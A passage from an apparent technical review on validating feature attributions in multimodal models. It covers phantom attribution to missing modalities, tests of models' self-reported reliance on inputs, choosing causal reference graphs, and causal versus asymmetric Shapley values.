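The scores therefore describe performance on cases with one decisive, editable region that an expert had already marked. Researchers could keep more cases by measuring how much each edit changes the model's output probability and comparing the attributions with those changes. The edits would still have to work, but the model would not have to answer correctly or change its answer after the edit.

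### Restoring a withheld modality

In a restoration test, the tester hides one or more modalities in a complete record, runs the model, then restores one modality and measures how the prediction changes. The restored value is the patient's own, so the tester doesn't have to invent a realistic one. But the prediction before restoration still depends on what replaces the hidden value, and the change still depends on whether other modalities carry the same information. If the scan and the spinal-fluid test give the model exactly the same information, restoring the scan raises the output by 0.20 when both were hidden but changes nothing when only the scan was hidden.

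Kamalov used this design with 307 participants who had mild cognitive impairment and complete data, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The models always had demographic data and cognitive tests. Kamalov hid every non-empty subset of the four costly modalities (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype), which gives 15 patterns, and then restored the hidden values. Phantom attribution is the share of the total that goes to the hidden modalities:

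$$\text{PAM}_s(x,M) = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} |\phi_k(x_M^{(s)})|}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\phi_k(x_M^{(s)})|}.$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden modalities, $K$ is the number of modalities, $x_M^{(s)}$ is the record after strategy $s$ has dealt with the gaps, and $\phi_k$ is the Shapley value of modality $k$. The study compared five strategies, using two baselines:

| Strategy for a hidden modality | Share, baseline of real patients | Share, average-patient baseline |
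|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average values | 17.8% | 0% |
| Average over 20 estimates based on the other modalities | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Fill in the average values and flag them as missing | 11.7% | 11.8% |
| Use a learned placeholder | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Leave the modality out of the network's input | 13.1% | 19.0% |

With real patients as the baseline, 12% to 23% of the attribution went to tests the model had not received. The other column is zero only because the filler and the baseline were identical. When all four modalities were hidden, the share rose to between 28% and 45%, partly because more modalities then counted as hidden.

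Predictive performance did not reveal the problem. All five strategies scored between 0.88 and 0.90, where 0.5 is chance, only slightly below their scores with complete data. Amyloid PET received the most phantom attribution when it was the only hidden modality. Restoring it also had the largest effect, changing the predicted probability by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases, compared with 3% to 10% for genotype.

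### Is phantom attribution always an error?

Kamalov argues that an absent test carries no information about the patient, so a faithful attribution should assign it zero. But the model responds to whatever replaces the test in its input, and a faithful attribution describes what the output depends on. Both points can be right, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.60 after a positive amyloid scan and 0.20 after a negative one, and ignores the memory test when it has the scan. Half of all patients have poor memory. The scan is positive for 90% of them and for 10% of the others. When the scan is missing, the model falls back on the memory test, so for a patient with poor memory it predicts

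$$0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.56.$$

The average prediction is 0.40 and this patient's is 0.56, so the attributions must explain a rise of 0.16. The baseline uses other patients' values. If the poor memory score is added first, the output does not change, because the model still has another patient's scan and so does not use the memory score. Marking the scan as missing then raises the output to 0.56. In the other order, marking the scan as missing leaves the average at 0.40, and adding the memory score raises it to 0.56. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.08, which means half the attribution goes to a scan the patient never had.

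This attribution is faithful, since the memory score affects the model's output only because the scan is missing. Labeling the 0.08 "amyloid scan" would be a mistake because it suggests that the scan showed something, whereas "amyloid scan unavailable" would be accurate.

The switch from one modality to another in the example seems a more likely reason that strategies with a placeholder, or with no input at all, receive credit than the one Kamalov suggests, which is that missingness may itself be informative. Missingness can be informative in ordinary hospital records, for example if doctors order a scan only when they suspect disease. But Kamalov trained these models on complete records and hid modalities at random, so the absence of a test was unrelated to the outcome.

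Phantom attribution is more troubling when a strategy estimates missing values. A PET result may be estimated entirely from the memory test and the MRI, in which case crediting PET hides the real source. Estimated values can also distort the other scores. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) found that filling gaps before calculating Shapley values introduced systematic bias, with a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods that leave them unfilled.

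One alternative is to divide the credit only among the observed modalities. If we start from a record with every test marked as missing, the memory score in the example would get the whole 0.16. This fits SHAP's condition that an absent input gets zero, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists as "missingness". But a zero that follows from a definition doesn't show how the model handles missing data, and it could hide a filler value that pushes a patient's risk the wrong way. The filler's effect is therefore worth reporting separately.

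### Would the missing test change the prediction?

A doctor looking at an incomplete record may want to know whether to order another test. Kamalov had four language models turn the attributions for 40 of the participants into 51,200 short reports for a memory-clinic physician. Some reports included a claim about whether obtaining a missing test would change the assessment. Kamalov checked these claims by restoring the test, and counted the assessment as changed if the predicted probability moved by at least 0.10.

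| Instructions to the language model | Three open-weight models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions and a list of observed tests | 39% correct | 17% correct |
| The same, with the missing tests named | 27% | 6% |
| A fixed template | 41% | 82% |
| The template, with verification | 69% | 99.9% |

Before verification, the open-weight models usually overstated the value of the missing test, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 more often said it would make no difference. None of them had the information to judge this, because an attribution describes a model's current prediction, not how that model would respond to a new result.

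Verification compared each claim with the restored prediction and sent wrong claims back for revision up to three times. The same restored predictions determined the score, so the 99.9% shows that the model could follow corrections, not that it could work out the value of a test. Across all four sets of instructions, restoring the test changed the prediction in about 26% of the cases that the open-weight models discussed and 17% of those that Claude Sonnet 5.5 discussed. Always answering "no change" would therefore have been right about 74% and 83% of the time, which is better than the verified open-weight reports and about as good as Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the template.

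A clinic can't restore a missing test result, but it could run the model with several possible results and report whether any of them would change the prediction much. Kamalov recommends either basing statements about missing tests on runs of the model or leaving those statements out.

The study's most important limitation, which Kamalov acknowledges, is that its ground truth concerns the model and not the patient. If restoring a PET result raises the predicted risk by 0.15, the result does affect the model's prediction. But the model may be wrong to respond that way, and the test may not help the patient.

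### Asking models what they rely on

Some models can describe their reliance on a modality, and the same interventions can test these descriptions. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, ran two such tests on ten vision-language models. In one, they gave a model both inputs, asked what answer each would support alone, and then ran the model on each input alone. In the other, they gave it one input, asked it to predict its answer with both, and then supplied the missing input.

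The researchers used four tasks. One was to identify a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two were mathematical problems, one about whether a function is even or odd and the other about the maximum flow through a network. In both, the text and the image contained the same information. The last task was to answer questions about driving scenes, with six camera views split into two sets of three. Ten models, four tasks and two choices of missing input gave 80 settings. The table shows the median percentage of answers that changed when the researchers restored the missing input.

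| Task | Change the models predicted | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Even or odd functions | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

The actual change exceeded the predicted change in 78 of the 80 settings, and no answers changed in the other two. When given both inputs, the models also made one input appear sufficient more often than it was. For film genres, both inputs appeared necessary in 14% of cases, but neither input alone reproduced the answer given with both in 38%.

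The size of the gap depends partly on the experiment's design, so the exact figure isn't a fixed property of the models. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a changed answer, but the median change was still 62.9% under a more lenient rule. The prompt told models that repeating their current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. In a test with two of the models, removing this hint raised the median predicted change for film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%. Asking for a self-report changed some answers by itself, but the gap remained when Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt on both sides of the comparison. The models do seem to underestimate how much a missing input matters.

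In the mathematical problems, the text and the image were equivalent, yet restoring the text changed up to 82% of one model's answers. A model therefore may not treat two modalities as interchangeable even when they carry the same information.

The driving questions show the opposite weakness in removal tests. In 59% of cases, the model gave the same answer with either set of cameras alone as with both, so the test couldn't show which set it had used. Among the cases where one set stood out, the models' self-reports identified the set with the relevant evidence 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the removal test. This doesn't mean the self-reports are more faithful, because a model can recognise which camera shows the relevant object without having used that camera to answer.

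## Choosing a causal reference, including a disputed one

Restoring a test result and rerunning a model shows whether the model depends on that test, but not whether the test measures a cause of disease. To check a claim about the world, researchers need a causal reference, which is a mechanism, graph or ordering that other evidence has already established. The memory clinic would have to compare its attributions with evidence about the disease itself before using them to argue that protein changes drive memory loss.

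A good reference is more certain than the claim under test and comes from somewhere other than the model's training data. In the kidney example, where insulin prescriptions only reflected diabetes, experts who relied on the same hospital records might draw an arrow from insulin to kidney disease. The attributions would then agree with the experts' graph even though both were wrong.

### Physical devices with known mechanisms

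In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) describe two computer-controlled devices they built to test algorithms on real data. One is a wind tunnel with fans and barometers. The other, a light tunnel, is better suited to multimodal work because it produces both images and sensor readings. It has a lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarizing filters between them. Besides the images, it records 41 variables, including the light level at several points and the current the lamp draws. The computer can set 32 of these variables directly, and the tunnel can collect tens of thousands of images a day.

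Gamella and colleagues drew a causal graph of each device from physics and their own experiments, then checked the arrows with further randomized experiments. The absence of an arrow is less certain, because an effect can be too weak to detect. Some variables are also confounded. For example, the weather outside affects all the wind tunnel's barometers at once.

The light tunnel could be a good test of multimodal attributions. The lamp's settings determine both the current and the light that reaches the sensors, so the current predicts the light level without causing it. *Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance*, a 2024 paper that uses the tunnel, lists the causes of one sensor's reading as the lamp's three colour settings and two small LEDs near the sensor, but not the current. If a model predicted that reading from the camera image and the current, a faithful attribution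 might give the current a large share. Researchers could then change a setting on the current sensor, which would alter its reading but not the light. If the prediction changed, the attribution would be faithful, even though the current reading does not affect the light.

Gamella and colleagues found that relying on non-causal inputs can make a model fragile. When they predicted a light reading from the tunnel's other numerical variables, models with these extra inputs were more accurate on data like the training data but did worse when an intervention affected those inputs. The model that used only the lamp's colour settings was the most stable.

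None of the case studies in *The Causal Chambers* tests feature attributions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) uses the light tunnel's images and sensor readings to test methods that try to recover the underlying causal variables, not to test attributions. The tunnel is still a promising resource for validating multimodal attributions.

Real devices can also reveal failures that don't appear in simulations. Gamella and colleagues ran a program that searches for the equation behind a set of measurements. On simulated data, it found the correct law for how the two filters dim the light in every run. On real data from the tunnel, the equation it found depended on its random starting point. But the devices are much simpler than a cell or a brain, so a method that works on them may fail when applied to a disease.

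### Simulations from known equations

A simulation lets researchers know the correct attribution for every input, but only for the equations they chose. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map had 458 grid cells, with correlations between cells taken from real observations. They then calculated an artificial climate outcome by adding up a separate effect for each cell:

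$$F(X) = C_1(X_1) + C_2(X_2) + \dots + C_{458}(X_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is piecewise linear, with $C_i(0) = 0$. With a baseline of zero, the correct attribution to cell $i$ is therefore $C_i(x_i)$. A neural network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained over 99% of the variance in the outcome on the rest. Attributions from integrated gradients and occlusion had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the correct ones. Plain gradients had a correlation of about 0 because they measure how sensitive the output is to a cell rather than how much the cell contributed.

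Occlusion applied to $F$ itself would be exactly right, because setting cell $i$ to zero removes only $C_i(x_i)$. The missing 0.2 must therefore come from differences between the network and $F$, which Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge made perfect agreement impossible. Neighbouring cells have similar temperatures, so a network could learn $x_1 + x_2$ where the true function is $2x_1$ and lose little accuracy. A faithful attribution would then credit both cells, although only the first affects the outcome. Adding up the scores within a region would largely correct this, since the total is almost the same either way. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) study correlated inputs in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*.

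The benchmark's equation is artificial, with randomly generated slopes, so recovering it provides no information about the real climate. The benchmark also has only one modality. It is closer to the planted mechanisms described earlier than to a reference for claims about the ocean. A simulation based on the actual physics would be more relevant, but its accuracy would depend on how well its equations describe the world.

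Even when the mechanism is perfectly known, the wrong comparison can make attributions look better than they are. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, simulated a network of 128 genes and trained a model to predict how cells respond when one gene is perturbed. They computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backward through a neural network and divides it among the inputs. With the full network as the reference, the attributions to the perturbed gene's normal activity identified its direct targets only modestly better than chance, and they didn't show whether the effects were positive or negative.

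Biologists rarely know a full network, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried a partial reference. For each perturbed gene, they took the six other genes that responded most strongly and revealed only which of them were direct targets. The attributions matched these targets much better than they matched randomly chosen ones. But they matched the real network no better than they matched randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows. The attributions identified genes that respond strongly but did not separate direct targets from the rest. A researcher who compared them only with random targets would have concluded that the model had learned the network.

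### Gene perturbations in real cells

Laboratory perturbations provide evidence from living cells instead of equations. With CRISPR interference, for example, researchers turn down a chosen gene and then measure how the activity of other genes changes. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) used such an experiment on more than 640,000 cells to test Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in 30 million cells.

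The scores came from the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on one gene when processing another. Attention weights describe one step inside the model and are not feature attributions, but biologists often use them in a similar way, as evidence that one gene regulates another. For each of 280 perturbed genes, Kendiukhov measured how well several scores identified the genes whose activity changed (0.5 is again chance):

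| Score | First cell type | Second cell type |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |

The second cell type had 1,167 perturbations. A score of 0.70 does not show that Geneformer had learned which genes regulate which. A gene's variance did much better, even though it takes no account of which gene was perturbed, presumably because some genes respond to almost any perturbation. Predictions from a few simple statistics about each gene did not improve when attention was added.

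The experiment gives strong evidence that turning down one gene changes another in those cells. It doesn't show whether the effect is direct, and the effect may not hold in other tissues. Kendiukhov acknowledges that there was no positive control, meaning a method already known to recover regulation between pairs of genes in this setting. The poor result for attention could therefore be partly due to the test. Geneformer's input was also limited to RNA, so the study can't show whether attributions identify the right modality.

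A perturbation experiment is an independent reference only if the model didn't train on it. *Mapping enhancer–gene regulatory interactions from single-cell data* trains its models on CRISPR results from a leukaemia cell line, so those results can't independently validate the models. *Central Dogma Transformer II* has the same problem when it compares a model's gradients with the kind of perturbation data the model was trained on. It also includes a more independent check, on a drug target held out of training. The gradients matched clinical and preclinical findings in five of ten functional categories, and the paper describes the other five as untested predictions. Some of these may prove correct, but if matches count as support and mismatches count as new predictions, no result could count against the model.

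*MultiFlow* comes closer to a multimodal test. Its model predicts both RNA and chromatin accessibility, a measure of which stretches of DNA are open for use. The paper uses gradients to link open stretches to genes, then checks the links against known biology. A stronger reference would be perturbations measured in both modalities. *Simultaneous capture of single cell RNA-seq, ATAC-seq, and CRISPR perturbation* (Shevade, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to collect these data, recording RNA, chromatin accessibility and the perturbed gene in the same cell. The study used the method to work out gene networks and did not test attributions, but the method would suit a multimodal attribution test. A 2024 review, *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues), called it an open question how to check whether explanations give each modality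 the right credit.

### Randomized trials and the order of events

A randomized trial is usually the most direct reference for claims about patients. People who eat more food containing beta-carotene tend to have less lung cancer, so a model trained on dietary data could faithfully associate beta-carotene with a lower risk. In a large Finnish trial published in 1994, researchers randomly assigned male smokers to take beta-carotene supplements or not. Lung cancer was more common among those who took them.

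The trial is independent of any dietary data used to train the model. It is strong evidence that these supplements don't protect smokers, but much weaker evidence about carrots or about nonsmokers. A trial usually tests one or two treatments, so it might settle whether one arrow belongs in a graph that has dozens.

Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, can cover more variables but show only the order of events. In type 1 diabetes, for instance, antibodies against the insulin-producing cells usually appear months or years before symptoms, so the symptoms can't have caused them. But the antibodies may not cause the disease either, since most researchers think other parts of the immune system do most of the damage. An attribution that ranks the antibodies highly fits the order of events, but it would be a mistake to expect that removing them would prevent diabetes.

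The observed order also depends on the measurements, because a sensitive test can detect a late change before a crude test detects an early one. If the order comes from the same patients as the model's training data, the order and the data can share these errors, so an order from a different group of patients is better.

### Searching the literature for support

Many papers compare the top-ranked features with published findings, which is easy to do but hard to interpret. *Robust Multi-Omics Integration from Incomplete Modalities Significantly Improves Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. Its model, MOIRA, distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from people without cognitive impairment using five kinds of data from brain tissue collected after death: gene activity, chemical marks on DNA, microRNAs (short molecules that regulate genes),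 proteins and metabolites.

In one study, researchers calculated integrated gradients in 100 repeated experiments and chose the 12 features in each modality that most often ranked in the top 10%. They then searched for published links between these 60 features and Alzheimer's disease, and found at least one for 57 of them. They concluded that the features are biologically meaningful.

The count of 57 means little unless we know how often other features would also have published support. Before training, Park and colleagues kept only the 200 features in each modality that were most strongly associated with the diagnosis, so even a random choice from these would favour features connected with the disease. If 90% of them had some published support, 60 random features would include 54 with support on average, and at least 57 about 14% of the time. If only half had support, a random choice would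 almost never include 57. Park and colleagues don't report what share of the retained features had support.

The search also used loose criteria for what counted as support. A feature qualified if an earlier machine learning study had found it important, but some of those studies had used the same brain tissue data, so two models that learned the same quirk of the dataset would seem to confirm each other. A feature also qualified if its level differed between patients and healthy people, but such a difference can be a result of the disease, particularly in tissue collected after death.

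A fairer test would add 60 random features, 12 from the remaining 188 in each modality, and mix them with the top 60. People who didn't know which group each feature came from would then search the literature for all 120 under the same rules, leaving out studies of the same data. Comparing the two groups would show whether the top features had more support than random ones. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) describes an earlier study that also used a random comparison, in which the genes with the highest SHAP values worked better than a random subset for grouping samples. Even a clear difference in literature support would mostly show that the top features are associated with the disease, since few of the sources establish causes.

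### How a disputed graph becomes a benchmark

An expert graph combines many findings into one set of arrows, which can hide that some are better supported than others. A well-known example is the protein-signalling network that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. They measured 11 proteins and lipids in thousands of individual human immune cells, using chemicals to activate or block some of these molecules. A program then inferred a causal graph with 17 arrows, most of which matched what biologists already believed.

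Real data with interventions and a widely accepted graph are rare, so the network became a standard benchmark for programs that infer causes from data. Researchers often treat it as the truth, but some papers use the 17 arrows, while others use 20 to include connections from the biological literature that the program had missed. The program also inferred that the enzyme PLCγ affects the lipid PIP3, whereas the literature suggested the reverse. Signalling pathways also contain feedback loops, which a graph without cycles can't represent.

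A method's score can therefore depend on which version is used. The 17-arrow version also came from these measurements, so it isn't an independent reference for models trained on them. Other parts of the network are better established. For example, many separate experiments support the chain from the protein Raf to Mek to Erk. All 11 measurements are of one kind, so the network can't be used to test how a model divides attribution between modalities.

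The examples so far differ in both certainty and independence:

| Reference | Example | Certainty | Independent of the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical device | Light tunnel | High for the arrows tested by experiment, lower for missing arrows | Yes, the graph comes from physics and separate experiments |
| Simulation | Sea temperature benchmark | Exact for the equation, but no evidence about the climate | No, the equation produced the data, though the attribution methods don't see it |
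| Laboratory perturbation | Turning down genes | High for a change in the cells tested, low for whether it is direct | Only if the model didn't train on the results |
| Randomized trial | Beta-carotene supplements | High for the treatment and people tested | Usually |
| Longitudinal ordering | Antibodies before diabetes | Good for the order, weak for causes | Only if it comes from different people |
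| Expert graph | Sachs network | Varies from arrow to arrow | Partly, since one version comes from the same data |
| Literature search | MOIRA's top features | Low | Partly, since some sources used the same data |

### What to do when experts disagree

Disagreement about part of a graph doesn't make the rest useless. Researchers can use a disputed reference if they deal with the dispute before they look at the attributions:

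1. Write each rival account as a separate graph, using the same variables. A vague disagreement about what "drives" a disease may turn out to concern one or two arrows.
2. Mark the arrows, missing arrows and orderings on which the rivals agree. If they agree only that one group of variables comes before another, use that partial order and leave the rest unranked.
3. Record the evidence for each arrow, and give most weight to interventions. An arrow that rests on blocking one protein and measuring another is better supported than one that rests on a correlation or on repeated citation.
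4. Either test the attributions only against the shared part, or report a separate score for each rival.
5. Write down the graphs and the scoring rule before computing the attributions, or at least before anyone involved in the choice has seen them.

The third step matters because experts can agree and still be wrong. Doctors long blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid. They changed their minds after researchers found that killing a common stomach bacterium with antibiotics stopped most ulcers from coming back. Rival graphs can also share a mistake if their authors relied on the same dataset.

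Researchers have to choose the reference graph before they see the attributions. Suppose two graphs make opposite predictions on three points. Whenever the attributions contradict one graph, they match the other, so even random attributions must match one of the graphs on at least two points. Anyone who chooses the reference afterwards can therefore guarantee a score of at least two-thirds on the disputed points by picking the graph that matches better.

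Reporting both scores avoids this. If the graphs also share seven predictions and the attributions match six of them, one graph might score eight out of ten and the other seven. Reporting only the 80% would suggest that the attributions support the first graph, when the two scores are almost equal. Giving the shared score, six out of seven, and the disputed points separately is more informative.

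For the Sachs network, this procedure would keep the chain from Raf to Erk in the shared part and either leave out the direction between PLCγ and PIP3 or score it both ways. The same procedure should apply to the dispute over amyloid and tau in Alzheimer's disease.

### Does this leave the interesting claims untested?

One objection is that this procedure excludes disputed claims, which are the interesting ones, and keeps only those that experts already agree on and don't need an attribution to confirm.

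Attributions can't settle which causal graph is correct. A high attribution for PLCγ in a model that predicts PIP3 shows, at best, that the model uses PLCγ. It is as compatible with PIP3 affecting PLCγ as with the reverse, because effects can predict their causes. It would be circular to use the attribution to choose a graph and then use that graph to validate the attribution.

Testing the agreed arrows is still worthwhile, because if a model's attributions conflict with relationships that experiments have firmly established, there is little reason to trust them on the disputed ones. A match is weaker evidence, since the agreed arrows may be easier to find. In the light tunnel, for example, Gamella and colleagues found that programs for inferring causal graphs recovered the strong effects of the lamp but struggled with the filters and the weak extra LEDs, even though all of these effects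 were known. Researchers should therefore include agreed arrows that are about as weak, and as hard to measure, as the disputed ones.

Attributions can also help researchers choose which disputed claim to test next. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* describes a study that used SHAP values from a model of protein responses to identify AKR1C3 as a possible cause of drug resistance. The researchers then reduced the production of AKR1C3 in cells, and the result supported the proposed role. The evidence for that role comes from the experiment, not from the SHAP values that prompted it.

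## Working out what the causal reference predicts

Once researchers have settled on a causal graph, they have to calculate the attributions to expect, because these also depend on the model and the value function. The earliest cause in the graph will not necessarily rank first.

### One chain, three sets of attributions

Suppose that A causes T, T causes N, and N causes the outcome Y:

$$T = 0.8A + e_T, \qquad N = 0.7T + e_N, \qquad Y = 0.9N + e_Y.$$

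In the memory clinic, A might be amyloid build-up, T a change in tau, N loss of brain tissue and Y later decline. The coefficients are invented. The noise terms are independent with mean 0, and A, T and N each have mean 0 and variance 1. The patient has A = T = N = 1.

The best prediction from all three inputs is $f = 0.9N$, because A and T add no information about Y once the model has N. The prediction for this patient is 0.9 and the average prediction is 0, so each method divides the difference of 0.9 among the three inputs.

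Marginal Shapley values replace a missing input with values from randomly chosen patients, which average 0. The expected output is therefore 0.9 when N is present and 0 when it is missing, whether or not A and T are present. N gets an attribution of 0.9, and A and T each get 0.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use a different value function:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)].$$

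This sets the variables in $S$ to the patient's values and lets the effects follow. Setting A to 1 raises T by 0.8 on average, N by 0.56 and the prediction by 0.504. Setting T to 1 brings the prediction to 0.63, whether or not A is already set, and setting N brings it to 0.9. The causal Shapley values are the averages over all six orders:

| Order | A adds | T adds | N adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, T, N | 0.504 | 0.126 | 0.270 |
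| A, N, T | 0.504 | 0 | 0.396 |
| T, A, N | 0 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| T, N, A | 0 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| N, A, T | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| N, T, A | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.231 | 0.501 |

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. This chain has only one such order, so the asymmetric values are those in the first row: 0.504, 0.126 and 0.270.

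All three sets are correct, but they measure different things. The marginal values measure how the prediction responds when someone edits a number in the patient's file. The causal values measure how it responds to changes in the patient, including their knock-on effects, averaged over every order in which the changes could be made. The asymmetric values measure how much each variable adds to what its causes already explain. For example, when A is 1, we expect T to be 0.8. This patient's T is 0.2 higher than that, which adds 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126 to the prediction.

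None of the rankings follows the causal order, which is A, T, N. The marginal values rank N first, with A and T tied at zero. The causal values reverse the causal order, giving N, T, A, and the asymmetric values give A, N, T.

Even the asymmetric ranking changes with the patient, the effect sizes and the averaging. For a patient with A = 0.5 and T = N = 1, the asymmetric values for A, T and N are 0.252, 0.378 and 0.270, so T comes first. If the effect of T on N were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the original patient's values would be 0.36, 0.09 and 0.45, and N would come first. N also comes first when averaging over many patients with normally distributed variables, where the mean absolute values are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.51. Researchers therefore need to derive the expected attributions for the cases they plan to score, and average them in the same way.

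### Why a root cause can rightly receive zero

A gets a marginal value of zero even though raising A by one unit would raise Y by 0.504. This is because A affects Y only through N, which is already an input to the model, much as smoking acted through blood pressure in the kidney example. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) warns against giving a model inputs that are redundant in this way once it has the outcome's direct causes, because they could lead to overfitting.

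For this model, the reference predicts a marginal value of zero for the root cause, so a large value would be surprising. This prediction holds for any coefficients in the chain, so it is more useful than a predicted ranking when the exact effect sizes are unknown.

It does depend on the model having an accurate measurement of N. Suppose the clinic's measurement is N plus independent noise with variance 0.51, which is also the variance of $e_N$. The best predictor then gives equal weight to the measurement and to the value that T would lead us to expect, so it becomes $0.315T + 0.45N_{\text{measured}}$. If N is missing altogether, the best predictor is $0.63T$. For a patient whose inputs all equal 1, the attributions to A, T and N are:

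| Model's information about N | Marginal | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0, 0, 0.900 | 0.168, 0.231, 0.501 | 0.504, 0.126, 0.270 |
| Noisy | 0, 0.315, 0.450 | 0.210, 0.305, 0.251 | 0.504, 0.126, 0.135 |
| None | 0, 0.630, – | 0.252, 0.378, – | 0.504, 0.126, – |

With a noisy measurement, T overtakes N in the causal ranking, although nothing about the disease has changed. A still has a marginal value of zero because the model has an exact value for T. If T were also noisy, A would help estimate it and would get some credit.

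The asymmetric value of A is 0.504 in every row. When A comes first, its value is the average prediction for patients with A = 1, and any ideal predictor that includes A has the same average. A constant value is convenient for describing the disease, but it cannot be used to tell which of the later measurements the model uses.

The noisy row is the realistic one for multimodal models. A graph might contain a variable called "tissue loss", but the model receives a scan with thousands of pixels and can only estimate tissue loss from them. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) discuss this gap between raw inputs and the variables people want in an explanation. They point out that changing one background pixel may not affect the prediction, while changing the whole background could.

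Researchers who choose the high-level variables themselves may also leave out an important one. In an example by Sani and colleagues, the prediction depends on a variable $Z_1$ both by itself and in combination with $Z_3$. If the analyst omits $Z_3$, a causally adjusted Shapley value for $Z_1$ can be exactly zero even though the correct value is not. A zero can therefore come from an incomplete graph as well as from a mediator that the model already has.

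### When observing and intervening differ

In the chain with an exact N, the conditional value function gives the same numbers as the causal one, because patients who happen to have A = 1 have the same average N as patients whose A we set to 1. A hidden common cause would make these averages differ.

Take only T and N, with the model still predicting $0.9N$ and both inputs equal to 1. In each row below, N averages 0.7 among patients with T = 1, but for a different reason:

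| Why T and N are related | Rise in prediction from learning T | Rise from setting T | Conditional values (T, N) | Causal values (T, N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T causes N | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.315, 0.585 | 0.315, 0.585 |
| T has an effect of 0.3 and a hidden cause explains the rest | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.315, 0.585 | 0.135, 0.765 |
| A hidden cause explains everything | 0.63 | 0 | 0.315, 0.585 | 0, 0.900 |

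The model and the data distribution are identical in all three rows. A method that uses only those two can't produce the last column, so the difference has to come from the graph.

*Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* (Liu and Ungar, 2021) gives a medical example of the last row. A model that predicts mortality receives both diastolic and systolic blood pressure but uses only the systolic reading. Conditional values still credit the diastolic reading, because the patient's cardiovascular health affects both readings. Liu and Ungar suggest grouping such inputs, since treatments usually change blood pressure as a whole.

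Observing an input and setting it can change the expected prediction by different amounts even without a hidden cause, if the input is an effect of something else in the model. In the noisy version of the chain, observing a laboratory result of N = 1 suggests that T is high too, which raises the expected prediction to 0.60. Setting N to 1 doesn't affect T and raises the expected prediction to only 0.45. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) has a similar example in which X causes M, M causes Y, and a model predicts M from X and Y. Observing Y = 1 raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.889, while setting Y to 1 raises it to 0.75.

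This can even reverse an attribution's sign. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) explains a mortality prediction for a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old. Age received +0.10 with marginal values, +0.16 with asymmetric values and -0.26 with conditional values, as if being older were protective. The person had low serum magnesium, which is typical of people over 40 in the data. When the conditional calculation added magnesium first, the expected age rose above 40, so adding the true age then lowered the predicted risk.

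### Three methods that use the graph

Asymmetric values, causal values and Shapley Flow need different amounts of causal knowledge:

| Method | How it treats missing inputs | Orders it uses | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Averages over cases that match the known inputs | Only those with causes before effects | A partial order |
| Causal Shapley values | Sets the known inputs by intervention and averages over what follows | All | A partial order, and why the variables within each unranked group are related |
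| Shapley Flow | Uses values from a background case, updated along the arrows | Those that follow one path to the output before starting the next | The complete graph and an equation for each variable |

Asymmetric values require the least causal knowledge, since the practitioner can rank a single pair of variables and leave the rest unranked. With no ranking, the method reduces to ordinary conditional Shapley values. Frye and colleagues also describe a "proximate" version in which effects come before their causes. In the chain, this gives 0, 0 and 0.9, so the same graph can support giving all of the attribution to N or most of it to A.

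The main objection to asymmetric values, from Heskes and colleagues, is that adding a causal arrow of zero strength can change them. Suppose a model has two independent binary inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. With no declared order, each input gets 0.25 when the output is 1. If the user declares that the first input precedes the second, the values change to 0 and 0.5, although neither input affects the other. Asymmetric values also can't distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence, because they rely on the conditional value function.

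*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that, when the graph is known, restricting causal Shapley values to causal orders gives the same result as asymmetric Shapley values. The choice between the conditional and causal value functions then matters only if some variables remain unranked or the graph omits a common cause.

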